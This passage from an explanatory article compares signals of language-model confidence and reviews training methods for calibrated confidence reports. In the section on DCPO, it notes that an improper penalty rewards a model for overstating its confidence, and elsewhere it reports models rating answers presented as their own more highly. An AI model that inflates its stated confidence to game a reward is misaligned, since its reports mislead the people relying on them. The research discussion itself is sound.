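Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than token probability does in one column and worse in the other. The ECE averages look stable only because changes in different combinations cancel out. Counting only clear differences, the better-calibrated signal switched in eight of the 20 combinations, and the signal with the higher AUROC also switched in eight.

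The average token probability rose from 0.15 after the bare question to 0.73 after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction. After a bare question, a model might begin with a full sentence, which leaves little probability for a one-word answer. An instruction to give only a short guess removes those full-sentence openings. A threshold of 0.5 could therefore reject most answers under one prompt and accept most under another.

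Stated confidence also depends on the form of the answer, which should not matter. Kim and Kang supplied the answer and asked models only for their confidence in it. On average, the models' stated confidence was 11 percentage points higher for the standard form of a correct answer than for another accepted form. It was only six points higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs it was lower for the correct answer.

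A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in, either in the model's own earlier turn or in the user's message. They tested all four options, so a model sometimes had to rate an answer presented as its own that it would never have chosen.

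The six open models were more confident when the answer appeared to be theirs. On MMLU, their confidence was on average 27 percentage points higher on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", and 18 points higher when written as a percentage. In the paper's summary, the effect is up to 26%. The difference in written percentages ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model. For GPT-5.2 it was 11 points.

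Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence. On MMLU, this lowered the average ECE for written percentages by 0.18. It works by lowering confidence, so it would worsen the calibration of an underconfident model, such as Fable 5 on the charts. The models' average confidences in the four options also still added up to well over 100%, even though only one option can be right.

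### The case for using stated confidence

Like token probabilities, stated confidence can rank answers usefully even if it is too high. In Dai and Wang's tests, its AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88.

Developers can also correct the stated values. They collect questions with known answers, measure how often the model is right at each stated value, and replace the value with that frequency. If GPT-5.2 is right 85% of the time when it writes 95, a 95 becomes 85%. Estimating such a frequency to within five percentage points takes about 200 answers at that value. Because the stated values cluster, a few hundred test questions are enough to cover the ones the model uses most. But the correction gives all answers with the same stated value the same probability, even if some are more likely to be right than others.

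The correction is also specific to the task. If fitted on Sánchez's chart questions, it would change GPT-5.6 Sol's stated 98% to 97%, which would be off by about 14 points on the documents. A new model version or prompt also requires a new test.

Some researchers argue that stated confidence reflects something the model uses. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 factual questions with four options each to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence using one of ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline to answer.

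Low stated confidence in the first round predicted which questions a model would decline in the second. This held for all four models, even after accounting for token probability and question difficulty. It also held after the researchers corrected the stated confidence using separate questions. Stated confidence and token probability correlated only loosely, at 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence therefore carries information about the model's behaviour that token probability does not.

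However, predicting what a model will do is different from predicting whether it is right. Stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 64% to 69%.

In the causal part of the study, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's internal activity along a direction that separates confident from unconfident cases, which moved the share of declined questions between 7% and 67%. But they found that direction by comparing cases in which the model gave more or less probability to declining, so it is unsurprising that changing activity along it affected how often the model declined. This signal is different from written confidence, and the experiment does not show that written confidence has the same influence.

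### Training models to report calibrated confidence

Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a right answer and ignores the stated confidence, so a model loses nothing by writing 100% every time. Fan and colleagues describe two methods that change the reward. In the simpler one, known as RLCR, a model that states confidence $q$ receives

$$a-(q-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a confidence of 90%, it gets 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong.

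If the answer has a probability $\mu$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q=\mu$, because the squared term is a proper score. For $\mu=0.7$, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40. The separate reward for a right answer is necessary because, with the squared term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0%. With both terms, a model that states $q=\mu$ earns $\mu^2$ on average, so it always gains by giving an answer that is more likely to be right.

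The other method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the confidence separately. The model answers the same question several times, and the target for its confidence in each answer combines whether that answer is right with the share of all the answers that are right. In Fan and colleagues' version, the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, which is not a proper scoring rule and can reward exaggeration. If 70% of the answers are right, the target weights the two parts equally, and the model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it minimizes its expected penalty by stating 85% confidence rather than 70%.

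Fan and colleagues argue that changing the reward cannot solve the whole problem, because in both methods the model still samples its confidence as text. For a target $t$, the expected squared error of a sampled report is

$$(\bar q-t)^2+v,$$

where $\bar q$ is the average report and $v$ its variance. A model that writes 80% half the time and 100% otherwise is right on average if the target is 90%, but it still pays a penalty of 0.01. Training therefore pushes it to write the same number every time it is in the same situation. In principle it could still use different numbers in different situations. In practice, right and wrong answers ended up sharing the same few values. The reward is also a blunt tool, since it scores the number the model wrote without indicating whether a higher or lower one would have been better.

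Their alternative, CREDO, does not ask the model to write a number. They reserve two tokens, H and L, and calculate the confidence from their probabilities at a fixed point after the answer:

$$c=\frac{p(\mathrm{H})}{p(\mathrm{H})+p(\mathrm{L})}.$$

If H has a probability of 0.06 and L has 0.02, the confidence is 0.75. It can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can move it directly towards the target. Fan and colleagues report the best accuracy and calibration with this method on both maths and code.

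CREDO also uses a blended target with a squared penalty. This makes training more stable, but it pulls the confidence in every answer to a question towards the model's average accuracy on that question, which makes good and bad attempts harder to tell apart. Users also need the token probabilities to work out the confidence, unless the developer's software does it for them. None of the 19 services in Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison returned usable token probabilities.

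A low calibration error after training can be misleading too. Ibrahim and Zaki tested a small open model that its developer had trained to give calibrated probabilities. The model's median ECE was 0.128, lower than Jev's 0.157, but its confidence was almost no help in picking out its correct labels. Like the forecaster who always gives the overall frequencies, it was of little use for deciding which labels to trust.

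### Choosing between three signals

Suppose a curator asks a model when a little-known painter was born. The model reasons for a paragraph, answers 1873 and states a confidence of 90%. The curator asks nine more times, and seven of the ten replies give 1873. In the first reply, the tokens of "1873" had a combined probability of 0.97.

The last two numbers can both be correct. The 0.97 is the probability of writing "1873" after that paragraph of reasoning, which may already have reached the date. In three of the other replies, the reasoning led to a different answer. If the model had answered immediately, the two numbers would be hard to reconcile, because an answer with a probability of 0.97 has only about a 0.3% chance of appearing in seven or fewer of ten replies.

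To find out what the signals mean, the curator could collect all three for 400 painters whose birth dates are known, using the same model, prompt and settings. The results might be:

| Signal | Painters with this signal | Model right | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 90% | 160 | 75% | ±7 points |
| Seven of ten replies agree | 40 | 70% | ±14 points |
| Token probability of at least 0.95 | 250 | 80% | ±5 points |

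The test does not support taking the 90% or the 0.97 at face value. The curator would first need to find that the model is right about 90% of the time when it writes 90%, and about 97% of the time when the token probability, read at the same point in the reply, is close to 0.97. The agreement between replies does match the model's accuracy here, but 40 painters are too few to be sure. There is some reason to expect a match from a base model that answers directly. When a model reasons first, agreement can overstate or understate its accuracy, so the curator would want more cases.

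The curator can still use any of the signals by replacing its value with the corresponding accuracy in the table. The best choice is then the signal with the lowest Brier or log score on painters not used in the correction, after allowing for the extra work of asking ten times. A statistical model that combines all three signals might do better still, since each may pick up errors that the others miss.

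The choice may not affect the decision. If the museum prints a date only when it is at least 95% certain, the curator would have to look the date up, because all three corrected figures are below 95%. If 72% were enough, the decision would depend on the signal, and the curator would need the larger test.

Without any test questions, the curator cannot read any of the three numbers as the chance that 1873 is right. The seven matching replies would then only help estimate how often the model answers 1873, and with ten replies, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. The three replies that differ are still a good reason to check the date.
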